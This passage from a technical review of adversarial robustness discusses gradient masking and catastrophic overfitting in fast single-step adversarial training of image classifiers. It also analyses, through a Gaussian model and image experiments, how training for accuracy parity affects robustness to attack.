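| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The iterative attack may miss the highest loss, so the true ratios could be even lower. A second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, showed a similar drop, from 17% to 8%. On MNIST, the ratio for FGSM fell on all five architectures tested, reaching 0% on two of them.

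Attacks on very confident models fail because the gradient is too close to zero. Here the gradient grew longer, which rules out that explanation, so the attack failed because the gradient pointed in the wrong direction. The loss-surface plots of Tramèr and colleagues show sharp bends close to the image, which is consistent with this.

For each of about 500 correctly classified images, they also searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that were aligned with the gradient and caused misclassification. At budgets of 10/255 and 16/255, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. The gradient was therefore no help on most images, even though iterative attacks fooled the network on nearly all of them.

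Transferred attacks provide the most direct evidence. An attacker who knows a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always use the same attack. This held for Step-LL on the three ordinary ImageNet networks, where it caused 50.7% to 69.6% top-1 error when Tramèr and colleagues computed it on the target itself and at most 43.8% when they computed it on another network. On the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, however, attacks computed from the network's own gradients caused 26.6% error, less than the 35.2% to 36.3% caused by attacks from other networks. The network already misclassified 22.0% of unchanged images, so the attack with full access added less than five percentage points.

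Examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other targets. An ordinary Inception v4 had an error of 39.2% on examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% on examples computed on the trained one. Training had made the attack produce weaker changes, because strong changes that the trained network had learned to withstand should still have fooled an undefended network.

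### Training on R+FGSM

The random step in R+FGSM exposes this masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained five MNIST networks on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, using predicted labels to prevent label leaking. Adding the random step to the attack raised the error on four of them by 13 to 36 points. The exception was a network that randomly dropped part of each input image during training. This probably made its training examples more varied.

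Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with R+FGSM for 100 epochs. It exceeded 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but reached only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD, so the random step did not prevent the network from learning a defense specific to that attack.

Wong and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Average robust accuracy was 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so robustness depended heavily on the seed. They then changed the attack by drawing the random start uniformly from the whole budget and doubling the gradient step from ε/2 to ε. Doubling the step alone gave an average of 26.53%, and changing the start alone gave 72.92%. Both changes together gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

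### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch takes its adversarial examples either from the network being trained or from one of several other networks with fixed parameters. The network being trained therefore influences only some of its training examples, and those from the fixed networks cannot become weaker as training proceeds.

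The table shows top-1 error on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. The last column shows the highest error across 20 attacks that Tramèr and colleagues computed on other networks, none of which they had used to generate training examples.

| Inception v3 | Unchanged | Step-LL on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Step-LL examples from itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
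| Examples from itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Examples from itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Step-LL and the transferred attacks rank the three adversarially trained networks in opposite orders. Judged by Step-LL alone, ensemble training with three fixed networks appears to make the model much less robust, raising error from 26.6% to 43.3%. Part of that increase comes from a stronger attack, since the approximation ratio recovered from 7% to 18%. A two-step iterative attack also became stronger than R+Step-LL again, as it is on ordinary networks.

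Ensemble training did not make the networks robust to an attacker with full access. They had about the same error under R+Step-LL and iterative attacks as the network trained only on its own adversarial examples. The defence does work against transferred attacks. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way finished first of 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the models.

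### Fast adversarial training

By 2020, many researchers considered FGSM training ineffective against strong attacks. Wong and colleagues argued that it needed only the right random start. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. To shorten training, they used two standard methods, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. They tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten starts.

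| Training | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training, but their CIFAR-10 evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They compare their result with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different architecture under a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same speed-ups, it outperformed their method by 4.6 points, though it took more than five times as long.

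Their MNIST results support the claim better. At ε = 0.3, the network trained with single steps had 88.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.9% for the PGD-trained network. At ε = 0.1, an exact solver proved 96.8% of the test images safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. A proof covers every allowed change, so gradient masking cannot explain this result. Single-step training can therefore reach the robust minimum, at least on small networks and easy images.

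Wong and colleagues found that the networks in the table's 0.0% rows had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Developers can detect it by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch, and can then use the version of the network saved just before the collapse. With this method, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but the network was 14 points less accurate on unchanged images because training had ended so soon.

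### Why the random start only delays the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a collapse in robustness during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

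They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at an image became almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

With the random start of Wong and colleagues, FGSM training failed only at larger perturbation budgets. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255, while the random-start version worked up to 9/255 but had 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the random-start version had already collapsed at 8/255.

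Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by giving the network more varied changes to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to either −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the network did not need to see values in between. They argue instead that the random start helps by making the total change smaller. Consistent with this, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random-start version, both with early stopping.

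The problem also occurs with two-step training and in small networks. Training with two steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 gave an average accuracy of 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points over five seeds, which means that some runs collapsed and others did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

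On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, random-start training collapsed to 0.1% accuracy after about three epochs, whereas plain FGSM training ended at 20.6%. The researchers could not explain this result and did not repeat the compute-intensive experiment with other seeds. It may have been bad luck, but it shows that the random start does not always help.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for each image:

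1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it pushes the network towards a loss that a single step can maximise. On CIFAR-10, single-step training with GradAlign gave these accuracies under 50 steps of PGD from ten starts:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
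| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign figures to 44.5% and 20.6%, and the random-start figure at 8/255 to 42.8%. The ordering at 8/255 therefore stayed the same under this stronger attack. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient.

### What the remedies achieve today

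De Jorge and colleagues sought the same stability with less computation using N-FGSM, the variant with stronger noise and no clipping. *FastAT Benchmark* allows a fair comparison because it trained more than twenty methods with the same architecture and schedule, using three seeds for each method. These are its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with standard deviations across seeds for the AutoAttack results.

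| Training | Unchanged | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, which in effect applies early stopping to every method.

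N-FGSM roughly matches the robustness of GradAlign in a third of the training time. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and still scored lower than N-FGSM. LIET, a 2025 method, works by removing label information during training, which suggests that label leaking and catastrophic overfitting are related. It scores within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in little more than a third of the time, and 0.1 points higher than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet.

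According to the benchmark, good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They clearly surpass plain PGD training, which scored 44.3% under AutoAttack but lacks the weight averaging that the single-step methods use. The best single-step methods perform about as well as PGD training with weight averaging.

Some fast methods also score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. SSAT, which adapts the size of the training step to try to prevent the collapse, scored 51.5% under 50 steps of PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack. That is three points above random-start FGSM training under PGD, but almost five points below it under AutoAttack. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 47.2% under PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. PGD must also have overestimated the robustness of at least one of the three ELLE networks.

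### Overfitting to one step size

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at ε = 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at many other values of ε. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, and it fluctuated when they moved the image in the opposite direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network's loss is low at the exact distance used in training but high between there and the original image. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found on ImageNet that their networks became robust only to the ε used in training, so they drew a new value for each image.

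*SORA* applies the same principle by varying the step size during training and adapting it to the curvature of the loss. The method compares the slope along the attack's direction before and after a step. If v is the second slope divided by the first and α₀ is the length of the step, a loss with constant curvature would peak at a distance of

α₀ / (1 − v).

If the slope halves over a step of 8/255, then v = 0.5 and the peak lies 16/255 away. If the slope changes sign but keeps its size, then v = −1 and the peak lies 4/255 away, so the full step overshoots it. The method draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and this estimated peak, subject to an upper limit. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

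Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine similarity between the same two gradients as an early warning of the collapse. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. They report that, with a single group of settings, their method avoided the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried, while GradAlign and several other methods need tuning for each case.

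Other explanations concern what the network recognises in an image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training (2026)* compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen response. On this view, the FGSM pattern acts as the trigger, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training (2025)* finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had used for several classes at once. The finding does not show that this loss causes the collapse.

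### Why training does not repair the collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looked at the network's weights instead of its inputs. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

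Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training follows the slope of the loss, so on such a flat path almost nothing pulls the weights back. This explains why a collapsed network rarely recovers, but it explains less well why the collapse begins, since a flat loss does not push the weights towards the collapsed ones either.

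Pan tested a remedy for collapse on a new single-step method, which had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. With this rule, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 50.45%, compared with 29.1% without it. PGD training with averaged weights reached the same accuracy but took about twice as long. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 27.15% and PGD training 26.90%, but the rule was never triggered there, so the gain came from the underlying method.

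Four successful runs are weak evidence that the reset works, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. In another run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the network had lost its robustness on the test images, so the rule would not have triggered.

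### Reading a single-step score after single-step training

A high single-step score is least informative for a model trained against the same attack, because both robust and collapsed models can achieve it. The less robust model can even score higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network scored 43 points higher against FGSM after it collapsed than before, so a developer using FGSM to choose between copies saved before and after the collapse would have picked the collapsed one.

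Changing the attack slightly may not be enough to expose a model's weakness. The MNIST network trained on R+FGSM passed a test that included a random step, and Pan found that accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under ten steps collapsed. An evaluator therefore needs an iterative attack with many steps, preferably AutoAttack, given the results for SSAT and ELLE.

Two checks that need less computation can expose a failure, although passing them proves little. First, if accuracy under attack exceeds accuracy on unchanged images, the attack is not working. Second, testing FGSM at several budgets below the training budget can reveal epsilon overfitting without computing extra gradients. Adversarial examples made using another model provide a further test, which the tested model's own misleading gradients cannot weaken.

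Training a model without single-step examples does not directly optimize it to defeat single-step attacks. FGSM and R+FGSM can still miss many adversarial examples on such a model, as they do on ordinary networks, but a high score is less likely to result from training that disabled the attack.

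## Theory: why training for fairness can move images closer to the decision boundary

To make a classifier err equally often on every group, a developer has to move its decision boundary. Tran and colleagues argue that this move brings images closer to the boundary on average, so smaller perturbations can change the classifier's predictions. They prove this for a simplified model in which each image is a single number.

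### Accuracy parity and two ways to train for it

The fairness goal they study is accuracy parity. It requires, for every group a,

| Pr[ f(x) ≠ y given group a ] − Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] | ≤ a chosen tolerance.

If a classifier mislabels 10% of one group and 20% of another of equal size, its overall error is 15% and each group is 5 points away from it. Like attackers, developers work with losses instead of error counts. Write L for the average loss over all images and L_a for the average over group a. The penalty method minimises

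L + λ Σ_a |L_a − L|,

where the fairness penalty λ sets how much a difference between groups costs. The group-loss method minimises

Σ_a L_a^(q+1) / (q + 1).

The slope of each term is L_a^q times the slope of L_a, so the groups with the highest losses have the most influence. With q = 2, a group whose loss is 0.8 gets four times the weight of a group whose loss is 0.4. Tran and colleagues treat q = 0 as ordinary training, which is correct only if the groups are the same size, because the sum gives every group's average loss equal weight.

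The penalty method can favor a worse classifier, because when the two groups are equal in size and λ is above ½, raising the loss of the better-served group lowers the total loss. With the group-loss method, raising that group's loss never lowers the training objective.

### A model with one number per image

The proofs appear in an earlier version of Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They concern two equally common classes, each of which is also a protected group. Each input is a single number, x. In class −1, x follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and in class +1 it follows one with mean 1 and a larger standard deviation, K. The classifier returns +1 if x is above a threshold θ, which lies between −1 and 1. An attacker can move x by at most ε, and the distance from x to the boundary is |x − θ|.

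If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the classifier mislabels a share 1 − Φ(θ + 1) of the narrow class and Φ((θ − 1)/K) of the wide one. Setting these equal gives the fair threshold:

θ_fair = −1 + 2/(K + 1).

The natural threshold minimises natural error. It lies where the two density curves cross, because there a small shift corrects as many labels as it spoils:

θ_nat = −1 − 2/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + 4).

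The robust threshold minimises robust error. An attacker with budget ε has the same effect as moving the two class means towards each other by ε each, so the formula is that of the natural threshold with shifted means:

θ_rob = −1 − (2 − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + (2 − 2ε)²).

Tran and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1 and K above 1 but no greater than the smaller of exp((2 − 2ε)²/2) and 2/ε − 1,

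−1 + ε ≤ θ_fair ≤ θ_nat ≤ θ_rob ≤ 1 − ε.

The robust threshold also rises with ε, so the fair classifier has the highest robust error of the three. The same order holds for boundary error if ε is at most 0.5 and K meets a slightly stricter limit.

Under these conditions, K can be at most 5.05 when ε = 0.1, and the limit rises only to 7.39 as ε approaches zero. One of the two cases that Tran and colleagues plot, K = 10, therefore never meets them. For K = 10, the formula gives a natural threshold of 1.15, which is outside the allowed range. The fair threshold is still below the natural one for every K above 1.

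### The case K = 5, ε = 0.1

| | Fair | Natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Error on the narrow class | 36.9% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Error on the wide class | 36.9% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Natural error | 36.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Boundary error | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Robust error | 39.2% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Average distance, narrow class | 0.84 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Average distance, wide class | 4.21 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
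| Average distance, both | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.95 |

The fair classifier's robust error is 12.4 points higher than the natural classifier's. Natural error accounts for 10.9 of those points and boundary error for 1.5. Most of the gap would therefore exist without an attacker, and it reflects the familiar loss of accuracy from training for fairness. Tran and colleagues correctly say that fairness and robustness move the boundary in opposite directions, but here moving from the natural to the robust threshold lowers robust error by only 0.04 points.

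The rise in boundary error is still large in relative terms, with the attack success rate going from 1.1% to 3.6%. All of the increase falls on the narrow class, where the share of images an attack can flip rises from 0.9% to 3.8%. That share falls slightly in the wide class. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that fairness training can make underrepresented groups more susceptible to attack by giving them more influence. The Gaussian model involves a different mechanism, in which the group the classifier already served well becomes more exposed to attack.

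### Why the fair threshold minimises average distance

Tran and colleagues also prove that no threshold in the allowed range has a smaller average distance to the data than the fair one. If two equally common classes have equal error rates, the classifier mislabels as many negatives as positives, so it returns +1 for exactly half of all images. The fair threshold is therefore the median of the pooled data, and the median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average distance to them.

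This argument assumes that the classes are equally common, but it does not require normal distributions or unequal spreads. It also shows that average distance to the boundary is a limited measure of robustness, because the average includes images that the classifier already mislabels. A mislabelled image far from the boundary raises the average without making the classifier more robust. Boundary error avoids this problem because it excludes mislabelled images.

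### How the effect grows with the penalty

In the theorem, a finite penalty λ changes the ln K in the natural threshold to ln(K(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)). This logarithm reaches zero when λ = (K − 1)/(K + 1), or about 0.67 for K = 5, and the formula then gives the fair threshold. A larger penalty has no further effect because the classes already have equal errors.

| λ | Threshold | Gap between class errors | Natural error | Boundary error at ε = 0.1 |
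|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 44.7 points | 26.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 40.4 points | 26.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 33.3 points | 27.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 16.2 points | 31.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.67 or more | −0.67 | 0 | 36.9% | 2.3% |

Tran and colleagues describe the loss of distance to the decision boundary as proportional to the strength of the fairness constraint, but in their own model the loss accelerates as the constraint gets stronger and then stops. A penalty of 0.4 closes a quarter of the gap between the classes and adds only 1.3 points of natural error, while closing the rest adds another 9.6 points.

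The proof uses half the penalty in the stated training objective. With the objective as printed, every λ in the table should be halved, and the effect stops at λ = 0.33. With either penalty, this limit is below 1 for every K, so the model predicts that λ = 1 and λ = 2 produce the same classifier.

The group-loss method approaches the same fair threshold more gradually. Applied to the class error rates with K = 5, it gives a threshold of about 0.06 at q = 1 and −0.19 at q = 2.

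### The argument for a bounded loss

Tran and colleagues propose to soften the conflict by changing the loss. If s is the classifier's score, positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, the ramp loss is

min(1, max(0, 1 − y·s)).

It is 0 for a confidently correct score and never exceeds 1. The logarithmic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·s)), has no upper limit. When y·s = −5, so the score is on the wrong side by 5, the logarithmic loss is about 5.0 and the exponential loss, exp(−y·s), is about 148.

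The argument is that a wide class has many images far on the wrong side of the boundary, and an unbounded loss lets these dominate the group's average loss. To equalise the averages, training has to push the boundary deep into the narrow class. A bounded loss gives distant mistakes no more weight than near ones.

They support this with an intuition and plots rather than a theorem, but we can check it in the Gaussian model by setting the score to x − θ, keeping K = 5, and finding the threshold at which both classes have the same average loss.

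| Quantity made equal | Threshold | Error on the narrow class | Error on the wide class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.67 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Ramp loss | −0.33 | 25% | 40% |
| Logarithmic loss | −1.5 | 70% | 31% |
| Exponential loss | −6 | almost 100% | 8% |

The calculation supports the argument. With the logarithmic loss, the threshold moves past both the fair threshold and the narrow class's mean, so the group that training was meant to help ends up with less than half the other group's error. The ramp loss avoids this but leaves a gap of about 14 percentage points between the groups' error rates. Its robust error at ε = 0.1 is about 34%, lower than the fair classifier's 39%, partly because it enforces less parity. A steeper score would bring the ramp loss closer to the error count and shrink both the gap and its advantage in robust error.

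### Which assumptions carry the result

If the two classes have equal spread, all three thresholds are zero, so there is no conflict. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), which studied a similar Gaussian model earlier, notes that the best ordinary classifier then has equal error on both classes.

Unequal class sizes can bring back the conflict between fairness and robustness even when the classes have equal spread. For such classes, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* that robustness widens the accuracy gap whenever one class is more common. If both standard deviations are 1 and class −1 is four times as common, their formulas put the natural threshold at 0.69 and the robust threshold at 0.77 for ε = 0.1, while the fair threshold stays at zero. Moving from the natural to the fair threshold raises natural error from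 11.2% to 15.9% and boundary error from 1.6% to 2.5%.

The assumption that each class is a protected group matters more, because without it fairness can move images further from the boundary on average. Suppose two equally large groups of people each contain both classes in equal numbers, with class means of −1 and 1, and the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 5 in the other. The natural threshold is zero, where the groups' errors are 15.9% and 42.1%. If the threshold can take any value, the most accurate way to equalise the errors is to move it to about 2.05 or −2.05, where both are 42.7%. Boundary error at ε = 0.1 then falls from 1.7% to 0.9%. Average distance to the boundary rises, because it is smallest when the threshold is at the median, which is zero here. Robust error still goes up, but only because the classifier has become less accurate for both groups.

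Using a single threshold exaggerates how much fairness raises natural error. Tran and colleagues call their natural threshold the Bayes classifier, meaning the most accurate one possible, but with K = 5 a classifier with two thresholds does better. It returns −1 between −2.96 and 0.79 and +1 outside that range, since very low numbers are also more likely to come from the wide class. Its natural error is 16.5%, compared with 26.0% for the single threshold. The best two-threshold classifier with equal class errors has a natural error of 19.0%, so parity adds 2.5 points instead of 10.9. Boundary error still rises, from 1.4% to 2.5%. Neural networks are far more flexible than either kind of classifier, and the theorems do not cover them.

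The result also depends on using accuracy parity as the fairness criterion. Demographic parity, which requires the classifier to return +1 equally often for each group, makes little sense when the groups are the classes. In the K = 5 model, it would put the threshold at −1.5, with a natural error of 50%. Equal opportunity, which compares how often the classifier returns +1 for each group's positive examples, is undefined here because one group has no positive examples.

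Even where all these fairness criteria apply, meeting one does not determine whether a classifier meets another. Rivas and Frank prove that a classifier with perfect demographic parity can have any equal-opportunity gap from −100 to 100 points. For logistic regression under attack on their income data, a demographic-parity constraint changed that gap from 16.1 points in favour of men to 2.7 points in favour of women. A theorem about the decision boundary under accuracy parity therefore does not automatically apply to a classifier that meets a different criterion.

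### A theory in which fairness and robustness agree

In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that robustness of accuracy and robustness of fairness support each other. Chai and Wang (2023) set out the mathematics in an earlier preprint, *To be Robust and to be Fair*.

A classifier that gives each person a score between 0 and 1 can face two kinds of attack. An accuracy attack raises the loss on the true label, as PGD does. A fairness attack widens the difference between the groups' average scores by raising scores in the advantaged group, which has the higher average, and lowering them in the other. In Chai and Wang's experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a fairness attack at ε = 0.1 widened the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86.

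| Group and true label | Accuracy attack | Fairness attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, positive | lowers the score | raises the score |
| Advantaged, negative | raises the score | raises the score |
| Disadvantaged, positive | lowers the score | lowers the score |
| Disadvantaged, negative | raises the score | lowers the score |

In the second and third rows the attacks coincide, so resistance to one is resistance to the other. For the remaining rows, Chai and Wang compare images across groups. Take a correctly labelled positive x₁ from the advantaged group and another, x₀, from the disadvantaged group. They prove that

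change in the score of x₁ under the accuracy attack ≤ change in the score of x₀ under the fairness attack + √n · α · M · (d₁ + … + d_T).

Here n is the number of pixel values, α the step size, T the number of steps and dₜ the ℓ2 distance between the two images at step t. M is an upper limit on how quickly the classifier's gradient changes from one image to another. If the images are close and the gradient changes slowly, the attacks have similar effects on both. A similar bound holds in the direction from accuracy attacks to fairness attacks.

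The bound can be very loose for images. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, with steps that add up to 8/255 and two images that typically differ by 0.2 per pixel value, the last term is about 19M. A score can change by at most 1, so the bound is informative only if M is below about 0.05. Chai and Wang infer that training against one attack helps against the other because it lowers the first term on the right. But lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the bounded quantity falls. Their theorems make mutual support plausible but don't establish its size.

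The two theories are compatible because they compare different things. Tran and colleagues ask how robust error changes when a developer equalises errors on unchanged images. Chai and colleagues ask whether a classifier that resists one kind of attack also resists the other. In Tran and colleagues' Gaussian model, the advantaged group contains only positives and the disadvantaged group only negatives, so every image belongs to the first or last row of the table, where the attacks oppose each other. A fairness attack there would make the classifier more accurate. Chai and Wang also find that fairness training alone does not protect fairness under attack, which is compatible with Tran and colleagues' result. The benefit Chai and Wang report comes from adding adversarial training.

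## Experiments that attack fairness-trained image classifiers

Tran and colleagues tested their one-number model's prediction on neural networks that classify photographs. They trained networks with increasing fairness penalties, attacked each one and compared the error rates. The fairer networks made more errors under attack, but several gaps in the design make it hard to tell how much of the increase reflects a real loss of robustness.

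### Data, groups and training

Tran and colleagues mainly used UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 face photographs, at a resolution of 48 by 48 pixels. Some networks sorted the faces into five ethnic categories (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others), and some into nine age ranges. Other networks classified images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Tran and colleagues warn that predicting race, gender or similar characteristics from a face is a flawed task that raises deep ethical concerns, and say they use UTKFace only to demonstrate the effect of fairness on robustness.

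In all four tasks, the classes that the network predicts are also the protected groups. A fair CIFAR-10 network errs as often on cats as on trucks, and a fair ethnicity network errs as often on White faces as on Indian ones. A more common goal is a network that predicts one thing, such as age, and errs equally often for each ethnic group. The difference matters because, in the Gaussian model, fairness can move images further from the decision boundary on average when every group contains both classes, a case that none of these experiments tests.

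The experiments used three kinds of network: a small six-layer convolutional network (CNN), the larger VGG-13, and ResNet-50. The fairness penalty λ ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 2, as did q in the group-loss method. Each result is an average over ten runs with different random seeds, more runs than many robustness papers provide.

The main text gives a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 training epochs for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but the preprint's appendix gives a learning rate of 0.01 for both and only 50 epochs for Fashion-MNIST. Training length affects a network's confidence, and very high confidence can make a gradient attack fail.

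### More natural and boundary error

As λ rose, the networks' error rates on the different groups moved closer together, and both natural error and boundary error increased. Tran and colleagues estimated boundary error with the RFGSM attack at several budgets. They report the same pattern across datasets and architectures, and for the group-loss method once q is large enough. At small values of q, natural error on the age task sometimes fell, which they attribute to a regularising effect.

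The one figure they quote for the size of the effect comes from VGG-13 on the ethnicity task, where fair networks had boundary errors "up to 9% larger" than the ordinary network. The preprint calls this a relative increase, but the 2024 version drops the word "relative", so it is unclear whether 9% is a proportion or a number of percentage points. If the ordinary network had a boundary error of 10% on 4,000 test faces, a relative increase of 9% would bring it to 10.9%, or 36 more faces, while an increase of nine percentage points would bring it to 19%, or 360 more faces. The 9% is the largest difference they found, and they quote no average or spread across runs with it.

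Two example photographs show how boundary error can exaggerate the difference between networks. Both networks placed the child in the first photograph in the right age range before the attack. RFGSM left the ordinary network's answer unchanged but made the fair network choose 50–60. The second photograph shows a woman aged 50–60. The ordinary network put her at 30–40 both before and after the attack, while the fair network was right before the attack and chose 10–15 after it. Both networks are wrong about her under attack, but her photograph adds only to the fair network's boundary error because the ordinary network was already wrong. Across the two photographs, the fair network has two boundary errors and two robust errors, while the ordinary network has no boundary errors and one robust error.

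Across whole test sets, however, the fair networks had both higher natural error and higher boundary error, so their measured robust error, the share of images they got wrong under this attack, was also higher. Some of those errors would occur without any attacker.

It is also unclear whether fairness itself causes the extra boundary error or whether any change that makes a network less accurate would do the same. One test would be to apply the same penalty to random groups of training images. Another would be to compare each fair network with an ordinary one that has the same natural error, obtained, for example, by stopping training early.

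### A ceiling on boundary error

Boundary error cannot exceed one minus natural error, because it counts only images that the network labels correctly before the attack. Once the budget is large enough for every image to have an adversarial example, the less accurate of two networks must have the lower boundary error.

A network's boundary error can be at most 100% minus its natural error, and ordinary networks reach this ceiling at common perturbation budgets. *To be Robust or to be Fair* reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 had a natural error of about 7% on CIFAR-10 and a robust error of 100% on every class under PGD at 8/255, so its boundary error was about 93%. A fair network with a natural error of 12% could have a boundary error of at most 88%. If RFGSM measured a higher boundary error on the fair network at that budget, the attack would have to be missing many adversarial examples on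 the ordinary one.

The ResNet-50 that classifies ethnicity from face images in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* also had almost no correct labels left after ten steps of PGD, so a fairness-trained version of it could hardly do worse. FGSM left several times as many correct labels, but a second network could appear more vulnerable to it simply because FGSM missed fewer of that network's adversarial examples.

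The claim that fairness increases boundary error can therefore hold only at budgets small enough for a substantial share of images to survive the strongest attack. Tran and colleagues show their test budgets only on the axes of their plots, and no strong ℓ∞ attack has been used to find the largest budget at which the claim could hold for their networks.

### Distance estimated from confidence

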